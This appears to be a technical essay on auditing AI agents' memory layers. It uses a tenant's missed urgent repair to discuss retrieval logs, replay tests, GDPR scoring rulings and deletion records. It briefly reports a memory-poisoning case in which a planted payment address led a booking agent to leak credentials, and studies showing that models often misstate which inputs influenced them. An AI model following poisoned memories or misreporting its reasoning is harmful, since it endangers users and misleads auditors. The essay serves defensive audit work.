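Suppose the housing association's search adds recency, importance and relevance with equal weights and no rescaling. Recency starts at 1 when the memory layer stores a memory and halves every 30 days. The search drops any memory with a relevance below 0.15 and returns the best two of the rest. When Mara reports the dead circuit, three memories remain:

| Memory | Age in days | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Total |
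|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mem-57: Mara reported a dripping tap | 5 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.69 |
| mem-55: Mara prefers text messages | 9 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.21 |
| mem-41: Mara uses an oxygen concentrator at home | 99 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.10 |

The concentrator memory has the highest importance and relevance of the three, but it ranks below a preference for text messages because it is three months old. With an importance of 0.90, it would have scored 1.60 and come second.

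The log would contain these records:

| Time | Event type | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February, 09:00:00 | Formula or weights changed | Version 3: equal weights, 30-day half-life from storage, no rescaling, relevance threshold 0.15, two places; approved by the head of repairs |
| 3 March, 14:02:16 | Score assigned | mem-41; importance 0.40 on a scale of 0 to 1; rating model 2.0, prompt version 5; shown: the text of mem-41 only; not a default |
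| 10 June, 10:20:31 | Threshold applied | Search s-212; relevance below 0.15; excluded mem-42, "Mara works nights" (0.10) |
| 10 June, 10:20:31 | Ranking computed | Search s-212; query: the text of Mara's report; embedding model 1.5; formula version 3; three candidates with the values above; returned mem-57 and mem-55 |

The second record shows that the rating model saw only the stored sentence, which omits Mara's warning that a power fault couldn't wait. That omission during extraction may have led to the low importance rating that made the fact lose its place. An auditor can't tell from the log whether the model would have rated a fuller sentence higher, but could test this by having the model rate both versions.

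### Why the inputs and the losing candidates matter

A score computed during a memory search is lost afterward unless the software saves it. Mesa-LLM's code, for instance, adds up the totals, sorts the memories, returns the best ones and discards the totals. An auditor would have to recompute them, and small differences in the scoring rules can reverse Mara's result.

| Rule | Dripping tap | Text messages | Concentrator | Concentrator returned? |
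|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 3, as used | 1.69 | 1.21 | 1.10 | No |
| Rescaling, as in *Generative Agents* | 2.25 | 0.90 | 2.00 | Yes |
| Weights of 0.5, 2.0 and 3.0, without rescaling | 2.55 | 1.41 | 2.65 | Yes |
| Recency counted from the last retrieval, if a background process had retrieved only the concentrator, on 1 June | 1.69 | 1.21 | 1.81 | Yes |

All four rules are reasonable, and the search would have returned the fact under three of them. If the log doesn't record the formula version, the association could explain the outcome on 1 July with whichever rule suited it, and nobody could show that it had used a different one.

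The log should also include the losing candidates. If it listed only the two winners, an auditor couldn't tell whether the concentrator fell below the threshold, came third or was missing from the store. With rescaling, the auditor would also need the losers to check the winners' scores. In that row of the table, the preference for text messages loses, but it has the lowest importance and relevance, and the dripping tap's total depends on both values. Without that memory, the tap's total would be 1.00 instead of 2.25, and the concentrator would come first.

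The auditor can't rely on running the search again either. By 1 July the fact is 120 days old, its recency has fallen to 0.06, and the store may contain new memories. Relevance also changes if the association has replaced its embedding model. *Measure Before You Manage* avoids that problem by pinning the exact revision of the model. If the log includes the component values, an auditor can add them up to check the ranking without re-running the agent's decision.

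### When a score is a decision about a person

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Two rulings on credit scores by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) help show whether a memory score could count as such a decision.

The first case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21, 2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and for the erasure of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said that its clients made the decisions. The German court that referred the case objected that if only the lender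 decided, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

According to the law firm Michalsons, the CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. It is enough that the score makes the person ineligible in practice, even if it doesn't automatically trigger a refusal, according to Mondaq's *CJEU decides on use of automatically generated scoring values*. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether an exception in national law permits such scoring.

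Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out that the ruling did not settle how much the scorer must explain, a question that came up in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The assessor, Dun & Bradstreet, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", which an Austrian court found insufficient. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that the company must describe the procedure and principles it applied so that the person can understand which of her data it used. If the company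 believes that this would reveal a trade secret, it must inform an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

A memory score resembles a credit score in that software computes it from personal data, the person normally doesn't see it, and it can decide an outcome in practice. The repair agent can't act on a fact that the ranking keeps out of its prompt. For a tenant who depends on an oxygen concentrator, a five-day wait for power could well be a "similarly significant" effect.

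But the two scores measure different things. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes the question in SCHUFA as whether assigning a score to someone can be a decision. A credit score predicts how a person will behave, while an importance score of 0.40 rates a sentence about Mara, and its effect depends on which other sentences compete with it. The reason for the SCHUFA ruling is also weaker here because the housing association runs both the ranking and the queue. Mara can therefore challenge the queue decision itself, and a proper explanation of that decision would have to include the ranking.

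An ordinary memory score is therefore probably not itself a decision, although neither ruling dealt with one. That could change if the agent stored "Mara exaggerates urgency: 0.8", because the number would be a rating of Mara herself and could count against her in every later report, much as a credit score would. It could also change if an outside supplier ran the memory layer and kept its formula secret. The association would then be in the lender's position, unable to explain a ranking it relied on, but it could avoid this by requiring the supplier to provide the ranking records.

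Those records matter even if the score is not a decision. The association could truthfully tell Mara that it gives recency, importance and relevance equal weight, but she would learn as little as Dun & Bradstreet's customer did. An expert appointed by the Vienna court in that case said a useful answer would include the personal data used, the formula, the value given to each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after, so that the customer could check the answer. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes the company's duty as explaining the procedure, and the CJEU did not require it to hand over its algorithm. With its ranking record, the association could tell Mara in one sentence that her message from March ranked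 third when only two places were available, mainly because of its age.

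## Linking memories to a decision and checking it afterwards

The ranking record shows that the fact about Mara's oxygen concentrator lost its place in the search results on 10 June, but not what the agent did next. To connect memories with a decision, the log must also record what went into the prompt and what the model did with it.

### Retrieval and decision records

| Event type | Fields | Question it answers |
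|---|---|---|
| Retrieval made | Search id and time; query and what triggered it; ids and versions of the memories returned, in order; ids and versions of those placed in the prompt; reason for leaving any out; any refusal to answer | Which memories did the model receive, and which did the application drop? |
| Decision made | Decision id and time; search ids; ids and versions of everything in the prompt, with a hash of the whole; exact model version and sampling settings; output, including any tool call and its arguments; tool results; human approval | What did the agent do, with which model, on what information and on whose authority? |

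An agent that finds no relevant memory may decline to answer or pass the case to a person. If the log has no field for refusals, an auditor can't tell either outcome from a crash. The approval field should include the approver's name, the time and what the approver saw. An employee who saw only "dead circuit, ordinary queue" could not have noticed that the concentrator was missing.

Wang and colleagues would add each memory's original sources, whether it is still valid, and links to the actions and later memories it influenced. The software can log the sources and validity during the search, but it can't observe influence, so their survey labels each link in a log by its origin. An "instrumented" link is one the software recorded as it happened, an "inferred" link is a later judgement by a person or model, and a "declared" link is the agent's own account. An instrumented link can show that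 a memory was in the prompt, but whether the memory changed the decision has to be inferred, usually from an experiment.

For Mara's report, the housing association's log would contain:

| Time | Event type | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June, 10:20:31 | Retrieval made | Search s-212, triggered by repair report r-77; returned mem-57 (dripping tap) and mem-55 (prefers text messages); both placed in the prompt; no refusal |
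| 10 June, 10:20:35 | Decision made | Decision d-518; search s-212; prompt: instructions version 12, r-77, mem-57, mem-55; hash 41be…; agent model 6.3, temperature 0.7; tool call: book repair, queue "ordinary"; result: booked; human approval: none required |

### Four checks of rising strength

An auditor can test a past decision in four ways. Each demands more of the log than the one before.

| Check | Fields it needs | What it can establish |
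|---|---|---|
| Reading back the prompt | Ids and versions of everything in the prompt; the stored texts; the hash | What the model received |
| Recomputing the deterministic steps | Candidates and their component values; formula, threshold and number of places; rules for assembling the prompt | Whether the software followed its own rules |
| Re-running the model on the same input | The full prompt; exact model version; sampling settings; recorded tool results | How often the model makes the same decision |
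| Re-running it with one memory added or removed | All of the above, plus the text of that memory | Whether the memory changes how often it does so |

Recomputing a deterministic step shows whether it reproduces the logged result, while re-running a model shows only how often it does. *Inquest* (2026) describes an agent that searches for the causes of software faults and includes both kinds of step. Its tools depend only on a saved copy of the code, the memories and the query, so they return identical results on every replay, but the model can return different text even with the same random seed.

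The auditor should start the two re-runs at the decision, because repeating the whole task takes more compute and later steps may diverge for unrelated reasons. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps everything before the decision fixed, edits only the text given to the model at that point, and compares several outputs from the original and edited versions.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) gives an extreme example, an artificial chain of four steps in which a retrieval affected the outcome and the step before it had no effect. When Mahale changed the earlier step and reran everything after it, that step appeared to have exactly the same effect as the retrieval, because the rerun also redrew the retrieval.

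The auditor also has to give the model the recorded tool results instead of connecting it to live tools, because each re-run might otherwise repeat a real action, such as booking an electrician.

### Why a memory in the prompt may not have mattered

*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline-booking agent that retrieved five memories. One scored high on relevance but was harmless. Another looked routine but contained an attacker's payment address, and the agent used it and leaked the customer's credentials. Only neutralising the routine-looking memory prevented the leak, so an auditor who relied on relevance scores would have blamed the wrong memory.

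More logs of the same kind may not help. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) proves that if every run retrieves the same number of memories, the outcomes can't determine the value of any of them. Suppose, as a simple model, that the quality of a decision equals a baseline plus the values of the two memories in the prompt. Adding 0.1 to the value of every memory and subtracting 0.2 from the baseline leaves every prediction the same. In this model the data could show that one memory helped more than another, but not whether either helped. The association's search returns at most two memories, so its ordinary logs would have this problem whenever it returns two.

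Removing one memory and re-running the decision avoids that problem, but a result of "no effect" can still be misleading when memories overlap. If the prompt had contained two memories that mentioned the concentrator, removing either would have left the other, so neither would have seemed to matter. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) handles such overlaps with Shapley values, which average the difference an item makes over all the orders in which the items could be added. In a synthetic test where two steps acted together, the method gave them nearly equal credit (0.44 and 0.45) and a third step almost none.

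Effects can also cancel out, so a total effect of zero in a single run is poor proof that a memory did nothing. In Mahale's chain, half of the outcome comes directly from the retrieval and half from a later tool call that usually copies the retrieval but reverses it one time in ten. When the tool call reverses it, changing the retrieval raises one half of the outcome and lowers the other by the same amount. The total effect is then zero, although the retrieval's direct effect is 0.25 in size. Mahale chose equal halves as the worst case. With unequal halves the cancellation is never complete, and real agents will rarely balance so exactly.

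Testing each memory separately adds one re-run per memory to each repeat. With two memories and 20 repeats, that is 40 model calls, plus 20 with the original prompt. This is practical for a complaint but not for every repair report. Pan and colleagues likewise confine such replays to offline work and train a smaller model to estimate the results while the agent runs.

### Why the model's own explanation is weak evidence

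Asking the model what it relied on takes only one call. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested how far to trust the model's report. They gave models factual questions with a user's suggested answer and asked them to name any information they had relied on. They then removed the suggestion and collected four more answers. A suggestion counted as influential if the model had adopted it but gave the same answer at most once in those four tries.

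Nine of eleven frontier models acknowledged influential suggestions in only 1 to 31 per cent of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71 per cent, but it also credited 65 per cent of the suggestions that had made no difference. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 55 and 23 per cent. The best of the eleven scored 0.66 on a measure that counts both kinds of error, where guessing scores 0.50. Training on the results of such removal tests raised four small open models to between 0.85 and 0.90, so training can at least partly correct the weakness.

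Stored memories might produce different rates than user suggestions do. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) comes closer to the memory case because its prompts contained several documents. For 200 questions, the researchers asked the model which document's removal would change its decision most, then removed each document in turn to check the answer. They concluded that nobody should rely on the model's own report.

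The log should still include the reasoning a model writes before it acts. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested agents that had to move files, some of which were locked. When the researchers replaced an agent's reasoning with text written for a version of the task in which the lock was different, the agent tended to act on the replacement. Written reasoning can therefore influence an action, but it may omit the memory that prompted the action. Wang and colleagues classify any link between a memory and a decision as declared if it is taken from such reasoning.

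Having a second model read the log is an unreliable way to find the cause of a failure. According to Shah, the best models identify the step responsible only about 14 per cent of the time on Who&When, a benchmark for that task. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends a "decision rationale" field for every agent operation. If the model fills in that field, the log should label it as the model's own account.

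### How far a re-run can repeat a decision

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is, and at zero the software always picks the most probable token.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran 19 tasks ten times on each of six models from 2024 and 2025, at a temperature of 1. The sequence of tools was fairly stable across runs, with an average similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical. The arguments passed to the tools were less similar (0.69), and the final text was identical in under 5 per cent of comparisons. An auditor should therefore compare actions rather than wording. Most of the differences in arguments were harmless, such as "Alice" and "alice". In Mara's case, however, the queue is an argument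 of the booking tool, so a difference there changes the decision.

*Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports larger differences in medical orders. The researchers replayed 50 hospital tasks five times each with identical inputs. One small model, at a temperature of 0.7, placed an order in at least one run of 43 tasks. Its orders differed between runs in all 43, and in 26 of them it placed no order in some runs. The models were small and compressed, and the researchers say the rates don't generalise. *Making Agents More Consistent* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) reports running 42 tasks three times and getting conflicting answers on 38 to 74 per cent of them, depending on the model. The paper is from Weber and Taneja's company and also proposes a remedy.

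Setting the temperature to zero reduces the problem but doesn't reliably remove it. On their own machine, Bellibatlu and colleagues got identical text every time. Once the server was handling other requests, four of twelve test configurations produced more than one text in 20 calls. *Inquest* attributes such differences to batching, in which the server processes several requests together. The mix of requests changes the order in which the server adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which analysed 60,000 agent runs, also found that variation persisted at temperature zero.

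Other measurements look much steadier. *ProbeID* (2026) replayed 900 choices by a model three times on one server, and none changed. *MemCode* (2026) ran a memory system six times at temperature zero on 1,540 LoCoMo questions, and its overall accuracy varied by only 0.84 percentage points. But individual answers can change even when overall accuracy is steady, which matters here because Mara is disputing a single answer.

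*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) offers a likely explanation for the mixed results. Rounding differences matter most when a token's probability is between about 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly matter when it is close to 0 or 1. Clear cases should therefore come out the same way each time, but close calls may not, and I expect many contested decisions to be close calls.

A single re-run therefore provides almost no evidence, and even 20 leave some doubt. If the model never chooses the urgent queue in 20 runs, the true rate at which it does so could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

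A harder limit on re-runs is that providers retire models. Customers can't re-run a withdrawn version, and a newer one shows only what a different model would have done. An organisation that runs an open model itself can keep a copy of the weights. One that rents a model should do its re-runs as soon as a complaint arrives, or collect a few extra outputs whenever it makes a high-stakes decision. It should also log the exact version, since the provider may move a general product name to a newer model. The first two checks are still possible after the model is retired.

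### What current systems record

Few memory systems record enough to support these checks. Wang and colleagues rated seven of them, including Mem0, on how well they write and retrieve memories, handle conflicts, detect outdated memories and verify memories against evidence. All seven supported writing and retrieval at least partly. None fully supported conflict handling or verification, although Mem0 and one other partly supported verification. An agent using one of these systems could store both Mara's statement and the contractor's contrary claim with nothing to alert an auditor.

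The only entry in the survey's table with full support for both was a pair of security tools, Fides and NeuroTaint, which track how information flows through an agent. They monitor the memory from outside, and what they establish about a memory does not last beyond the session. The survey started with 15 works and followed citations to reach a total of 71, and no independent second coder checked the ratings. Its rating of Mem0 cites the 2025 paper, so it doesn't cover the April 2026 redesign.

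Vendors' documentation shows more specific gaps. Twilio's *Memory observability logs* lists events for creating, updating, deleting and retrieving the items its service stores. Zep's *Audit logging* covers what a customer's staff do in Zep's web dashboard. Neo4j's *Privacy and audit* describes a function that an application can call to record a sensitive read.

| | Twilio | Zep | Neo4j |
|---|---|---|---|
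| What creates a record | Each significant change, and each successful retrieval | Listed staff actions in the dashboard | An explicit call by the application |
| Agents' memory searches | Yes | Not in the audit log; separate API logs | Only where the developer adds the call |
| Memories returned | No common field for them | Not in the audit log | Only their number, unless the developer adds ids as metadata |
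| Agent's decision and model version | No listed event or common field | Not in the audit log | No dedicated field |

The Zep example shows why an operator should check what a product's "audit log" records. If an employee had deleted the fact about Mara's concentrator through an audited part of the dashboard, Zep's audit log would identify the employee, but it would not show the agent's search on 10 June. An operator needs records of both administrators' actions and agents' decisions. They should be kept separate, because administrators' actions raise questions about access and authority, while agents' decisions raise questions about information and reasoning. Both sets of records should use the same memory ids and synchronised clocks, so an auditor can see whether someone changed a memory shortly before the agent used it.

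Neo4j explains that recording every read automatically would double database traffic and log many reads of no interest. That is a fair objection to logging everything, but a repair agent could record only the searches it uses to make a decision.

A shared format would make such records easier to compare across products. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does as it runs, has been developing one for generative AI, a set of conventions now kept in a separate repository (*Moved*). TrueFoundry, a software vendor, reports that the current conventions define memory operations and retrievals as well as model calls, embeddings and tool use. The conventions are still marked "Development", so their names and fields may change.

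The common attributes TrueFoundry lists include the operation, the provider, the number of tokens, and the names of both the model requested and the model that responded. The two model names help with re-runs, but none of these attributes identifies the memories in a prompt. Greptime (2026), another vendor, notes that developers must switch on the recording of prompts and outputs. With the default settings, the association could confirm that a model call took place on 10 June but could not retrieve its prompt.

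### The four checks applied to Mara's case

The logged prompt contains Mara's report, the note about a dripping tap and her preference for text messages. It doesn't mention the concentrator, so the model can't have considered her medical need and dismissed it. An auditor would find that the agent followed the urgent-queue rule for medical needs, because that rule applies only to information in the prompt.

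Recomputing the ranking gives the logged result, so the search worked as configured. The association should examine the formula and the low importance rating rather than look for a software fault.

Suppose the association then re-runs the model 20 times on the original prompt, and the model chooses the ordinary queue 19 times. The original decision was therefore typical of that model with that information. If the split had been 11 to 9, Mara's wait would have been partly due to chance, and the model's inconsistency would be a second problem for the association to fix.

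For the last check, the auditor has to decide what a better search would have returned. Because there was room for only two memories, the one about the concentrator would have displaced the one about preferring text messages, so the test should swap them instead of adding a third. If the model now chooses the urgent queue in 16 of 20 runs, up from 1 in 20, Mara was very probably left out of that queue because the fact was missing. This is evidence of how the model tends to behave, but it doesn't show what happened inside the model on 10 June.

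If the agent chooses the urgent queue in only 3 of 20 runs, correcting the ranking would not have helped Mara much. The auditor could then replace the stored sentence with her original words, which include the warning lost in extraction, and repeat the runs. If the agent chose the urgent queue much more often, that would suggest the extraction step was the problem.

Both versions of this test require the text about her concentrator. From 15 July, the association also has to deal with her request to erase it.

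## Recording updates, expiry and deletion

To re-run Mara's decision, the auditor needs the memory store as it was on 10 June. But the contents of memory layers keep changing, and a memory can drop out of use in six ways.

| Kind of removal | Example | Who or what decides | Should the old value still answer questions about the past? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supersession | Mara's new phone number replaces her old one | A rule or a model, after new information arrives | Yes |
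| Merging into a summary | Three reports of a dripping tap become "recurring leak" | A model | Yes, if the originals survive |
| Decay below a threshold | A fact's score falls until the search ignores it | A formula | Yes |
| Scheduled expiry | "Scaffolding outside until 30 June" lapses | A date that someone set in advance | Usually |
| Deletion chosen by the model | The agent discards a note it judges obsolete | A model | Yes if the note was true once, no if it was always false |
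| Erasure requested by a person | Mara asks the association to erase her health data | The person, once the organisation has checked the request | No |

Supersession keeps the old value as history. Mem0 has worked this way since version 2.0.0 in April 2026, and its *SDK & Tools* changelog describes links from each new memory to the older ones it replaced. Deleting the current memory could bring a superseded one back into the search results, so if Mara had her new phone number deleted, the agent might start calling the old one. Version 2.0.4 added an option to delete the linked memories as well, but it is off by default.

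Merging memories loses detail unless the memory layer keeps the original text. Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* describes Memory Bank, a service in which a model combines new information with an existing memory. By default, the service saves a revision at every change, along with the newly extracted text from before the merge, so an auditor can tell the new part from the old. Revisions expire after 365 days unless the developer chooses another period.

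Decay does not change the stored memory, so it produces no event of its own. The only evidence of decay is the "threshold applied" record that the memory layer writes at each search. Expiry may not remove anything either. Mem0 hides expired memories but keeps their text, and a search can include them on request.

### What a single "delete" event hides

Mem0's *Memory History* documents how Mem0's hosted service records changes to memories. Each entry is labelled ADD, UPDATE or DELETE and contains the old and new text and the conversation that led to the change. It has an optional metadata field, but no field for who made the decision or why. According to Mem0's *Remove Memories Safely*, an agent can delete its own memories when the data becomes irrelevant or when a user asks, so a DELETE entry could record a deletion made for either reason.

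Suppose the fact about Mara's concentrator had disappeared before her June report, and the history contained only "DELETE, mem-41, 2 June". The association could not tell from this entry whether the model deleted the fact as obsolete, a retention rule removed it, or Mara asked for its removal. In the first case, the association should examine the model's judgement. In the second, the fault lies with whoever set the retention period. In the third, the association could hardly have used the fact on 10 June.

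When someone deletes a memory from Memory Bank, or its model deletes one that new information has invalidated, the service adds a final revision with an empty text. All the memory's revisions then become inaccessible within 48 hours. A deletion on 2 June would have left no revisions to inspect when Mara complained on 1 July, unless the association had copied them to its own log.

Deletions by a model need the fullest records because no person knows the reason for them. Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-R2*, train a model to choose between inserting, updating and deleting memories. They point out that a later failure may come from the latest operation, from a memory that was already corrupt, or from an update that overwrote something useful. To distinguish these causes during training, they save the memory state before a session and run the session several times from that state.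 An auditor who wants to repeat a model's deletion likewise needs the state of the store just before it.

### LEDGER's rules for changing a fact

*LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) presents a memory layer in which a language model reads each session and proposes claims, but fixed rules determine what happens to them.

A claim names an event, a slot and a value. The event is the message, document or tool result that states the fact. A slot is one property of one thing, such as the database that a payments service runs on. Before any rule applies, the software checks that the event exists and that its text contains the value. This stops invented values but not misread ones. For example, the value "oxygen concentrator" would pass if the message were "I no longer use an oxygen concentrator".

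Each source has a trust level. User messages, tool results and code changes have level 3, documents have level 2, and the agent's own messages and tool calls have level 1. The software then applies one of five rules:

- **Restate:** the value matches the current one. The software adds the event to the fact's sources and keeps the higher trust level.
- **Supersede:** the value differs, and its source is at least as trusted as the current one. The software closes the old entry and opens a new one.
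- **Dispute:** the value differs, but its source is less trusted. The software keeps the claim for audit and never retrieves it.
- **Introduce:** the slot has no current value, and the source has level 2 or 3. The software opens an entry.
- **Hold:** the slot has no current value, and the source has level 1. The software keeps the value as unconfirmed until a more trusted source confirms or contradicts it.

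An entry has a validity interval, which starts when a source states the value and ends when a newer value supersedes it. The paper follows one slot, the payments service's database, through twelve days:

| Day | Source and trust level | Claim or request | Rule and effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User (3) | PostgreSQL 14 | Introduce: opens an entry valid from day 1 |
| 3 | Project's README file (2) | Postgres 12 | Dispute: keeps the claim for audit only |
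| 5 | User (3) | PostgreSQL 14 | Restate: adds this message to the entry's sources |
| 9 | Migration log (3) | PostgreSQL 16 | Supersede: closes the first entry at day 9 and opens a second |
| 12 | User (3) | "forget the database" | Delete: erases both entries, the dispute and the events behind them; leaves a tombstone |

On day 10, the memory returns "PostgreSQL 16" for a question about the present and "PostgreSQL 14" for a question about day 6. On day 13, it returns no value for either question and lists the user's deletion request as the reason. Superseding a value removes it only from answers about the present, while deleting it also removes it from answers about the past.

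The rules are easy to audit because anyone with the claims and trust levels can apply them again and should get the same result. This doesn't show whether the trust levels are right. Suppose a hospital letter arrived in May, correctly stating that Mara had changed to a battery-powered concentrator. Because the letter is a document, LEDGER would mark its claim as disputed and keep her statement from March as the current value. A tool result would override her statement even if it were mistaken.

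Another weakness is that LEDGER dates a change by the message that reports it, because it doesn't parse dates in the text. If Mara wrote on 20 June that she had returned the machine in May, LEDGER would still answer that she had it on 10 June. That answer is false, but it matches what the agent had been told by 10 June, and a complaint may depend on either what was true or what the agent had been told. A log should therefore record when the agent was told of a change and, where known, when the change took effect.

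### Deletion and tombstones in LEDGER

A deletion request may give the ids of the source events or only describe the fact. If it gives ids, LEDGER erases every slot that took a value from those events. The ids can't single out one fact in a message that states several, so a request that cited Mara's message of 3 March would also erase the record that she works nights. If the request only describes the fact, a language model matches the description to known slots. As a precaution, the software adds to the matches any slot that the description explicitly names.

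For each affected slot, LEDGER erases the current value, past values, disputes and unconfirmed claims. It leaves a tombstone that records the deletion but not the value. If the user states the fact again later, LEDGER opens a new entry.

A tombstone's label can still disclose something. "Payments-service/database" reveals little, but "Mara/medical-device" would reveal that Mara had a medical device. Anthropic's *Redact a Memory Version* describes a more cautious design, in which redaction blanks a memory's content, path (the name under which the agent filed it), size and hash. It keeps the operation, the times, the ids and the identities of whoever made the change and whoever redacted it. Blanking the hash is sensible because a reader could otherwise hash a few likely sentences about Mara and see which one matched.

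Redaction is a separate step from deletion. Anthropic's *Delete a Memory* warns that deleting a memory leaves its earlier versions in place for a retention period. An auditor who finds a record of deletion but none of redaction should assume the old text was still readable after the deletion.

A variant called LEDGER+EP also stores the raw messages, because people ask about things that don't fit into slots, such as what the assistant recommended last month. After a deletion, it removes the events behind the erased values and any other message that mentions one of those values, along with earlier messages that name the slot and earlier messages from the agent about whatever the slot describes. It then blocks all of them so that the software can't reload them when it recovers from a crash. This errs towards removing too much, and Islam and colleagues did not measure how much useful detail is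 lost.

### How well LEDGER worked

Islam and colleagues tested the design on simulated work histories in which a coding assistant helps three users over 48 sessions. Facts change, outdated documents contradict them, and users ask the assistant to forget some of them. The researchers developed their rules on five histories with 512 questions, then ran the finished system once on five new ones with 526 questions. The same model answered the questions for every system. Full replay gives that model the entire history each time, and transcript search gives it the five most similar past messages. LEDGER+EP, in the mode shown here, adds raw messages only when the rules yield no fact.

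| System | Correct answers, development histories | Correct answers, new histories | Questions where a deleted value reached the model | Questions where the model repeated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replay | 82.1% | 83.3% | 46 | 4 |
| Transcript search | 74.8% | 78.5% | 39 | 0 |
| Mem0 1.0.11 | 66.8% | 66.2% | 18 | 17 |
| LEDGER | 90.9% | 88.2% | 0 | 0 |
| LEDGER+EP | 94.3% | 91.1% | 0 | 0 |

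The last two columns come from the development histories, with deletion requests that only described the fact. Full replay rarely repeated a deleted value, probably because the model could also see the message asking it to forget. But full replay still sent the value to the model's provider, so the first of the two columns is the one that matters for an erasure request. Since full replay always includes everything, 46 is also roughly the number of chances each system had to leak. No leaks in 46 chances is a good result, though a true leak rate of up to about 6 per cent could produce it.

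Mem0's figures need to be read with more care. The researchers connected it in a way that allowed deletion only by event id, so a request that described what to delete reached it as just another message in the conversation. They also used a version from before the April redesign, when an update still overwrote the old text. That version correctly answered 27 of 93 questions about the past, while LEDGER answered 69 and full replay 74. This is good evidence against overwriting, but we can infer little from it about Mem0 today.

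The trust levels made a clear difference on 67 questions where a document or the assistant had contradicted the user. LEDGER answered 62 of them correctly and full replay answered 31. LEDGER's advantage also grew with time. Over 540 simulated days, full replay fell from 89.4 to 70.5 per cent as outdated values piled up in the history, while LEDGER stayed between 85.0 and 93.3 per cent.

LEDGER failed on 47 of the 512 development questions, and none of the failures came from a rule applied wrongly. In 20 cases the model didn't connect the question with the right slot, and in 16 it had missed the first statement of a fact, so questions about the early period had no answer. An auditor should concentrate on what the model proposed and how it matched requests to slots, because they can check the rules by recomputing the results. A mismatched deletion request is the worst of these errors, because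 the fact stays in the store while the user believes it is gone.

Islam and colleagues wrote both the system and the simulated histories, using the same trust policy for each, so the test can't show whether that policy suits real users. The histories also come from templates and cover only nine kinds of fact. LEDGER+EP's lead over full replay fell from 12.2 to 7.8 points on the new histories, so the development results somewhat overstate its advantage. On LongMemEval, an outside benchmark of long chats, LEDGER alone scored just 41.0 per cent, because most questions concern a single detail buried in unrelated conversation. A mode of LEDGER+EP that always adds raw messages scored 74.8 per cent, the same as full replay, while using 1 per cent of the text.

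For Mara, the most important limit is that LEDGER does not delete facts from earlier snapshots of the store, cached model responses or run logs. It keeps its tombstones, which record deletions, and its list of blocked events in the same file as the memories. An operator who restored a snapshot from before a deletion would therefore get the deleted fact back without its tombstone.

### Event types for updates and removals

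| Event type | Fields | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fact superseded | Ids of the old and new memories; source of the new value; rule or model that decided; time recorded; time the change took effect, if known | Which value did the agent hold on a given date? |
| Memories summarised | Ids and versions of the originals; id of the summary; model and prompt version; whether a search can still return the originals | Where did this detail go? |
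| Memory expired | Memory id; expiry date; who or what set it; whether the software hid the text or removed it | Which policy took this memory out of use? |
| Memory deleted by model | Memory id and version; model and prompt version; everything shown to the model; stated reason; last date for recovery | Why did the model discard this? |
| Erasure requested | Request id and time; requester; how the organisation checked their identity; what the request covers | Who asked for what? |
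| Deletion completed | The eight fields below | What did the organisation remove, and what is left? |

Decay needs no new event type because "threshold applied" already covers it. An operator could instead use one "memory removed" event for all these cases, as long as the kind of removal and the decision-maker were required fields.

### What a deletion record should contain

Most deletion functions return very little. Microsoft's *Delete a memory item* documents a reply with an object type, the memory's id and a true-or-false value. That is enough for a program that needs to know whether its call worked. Someone checking an erasure needs eight fields:

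| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Request | Id and time of the request, and the kind of removal |
| Requester | Who asked, and how the organisation verified it |
| Scope found | Every item the request covers, and the method used to find them |
| Stores touched | Each database, index, cache, log and backup that may hold a copy |
| Result per store | Removed, rewritten, failed or pending, with the store's own confirmation |
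| Items kept and why | Anything in scope that remains, with the reason and a review date |
| Completion time | When the last store finished, or what is still pending |
| Block on re-ingestion | Which sources the memory layer must not read in again |

The requester field helps reveal deletions by outsiders. OSV's *CVE-2026-31244* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, reports that the Mem0 1.0.0 server did not check users' identity, so anyone could delete any memory. If someone had deleted the fact about Mara's concentrator this way, a log that recorded only a successful deletion would have given the association no reason to suspect an outsider.

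The scope can change during the deletion, since a background process may rewrite a memory after the search has found it. Anthropic lets the caller supply the hash of the expected text, and the service refuses to delete the memory if the text has changed. The deletion record should list such a refusal as a failure, so that someone searches again.

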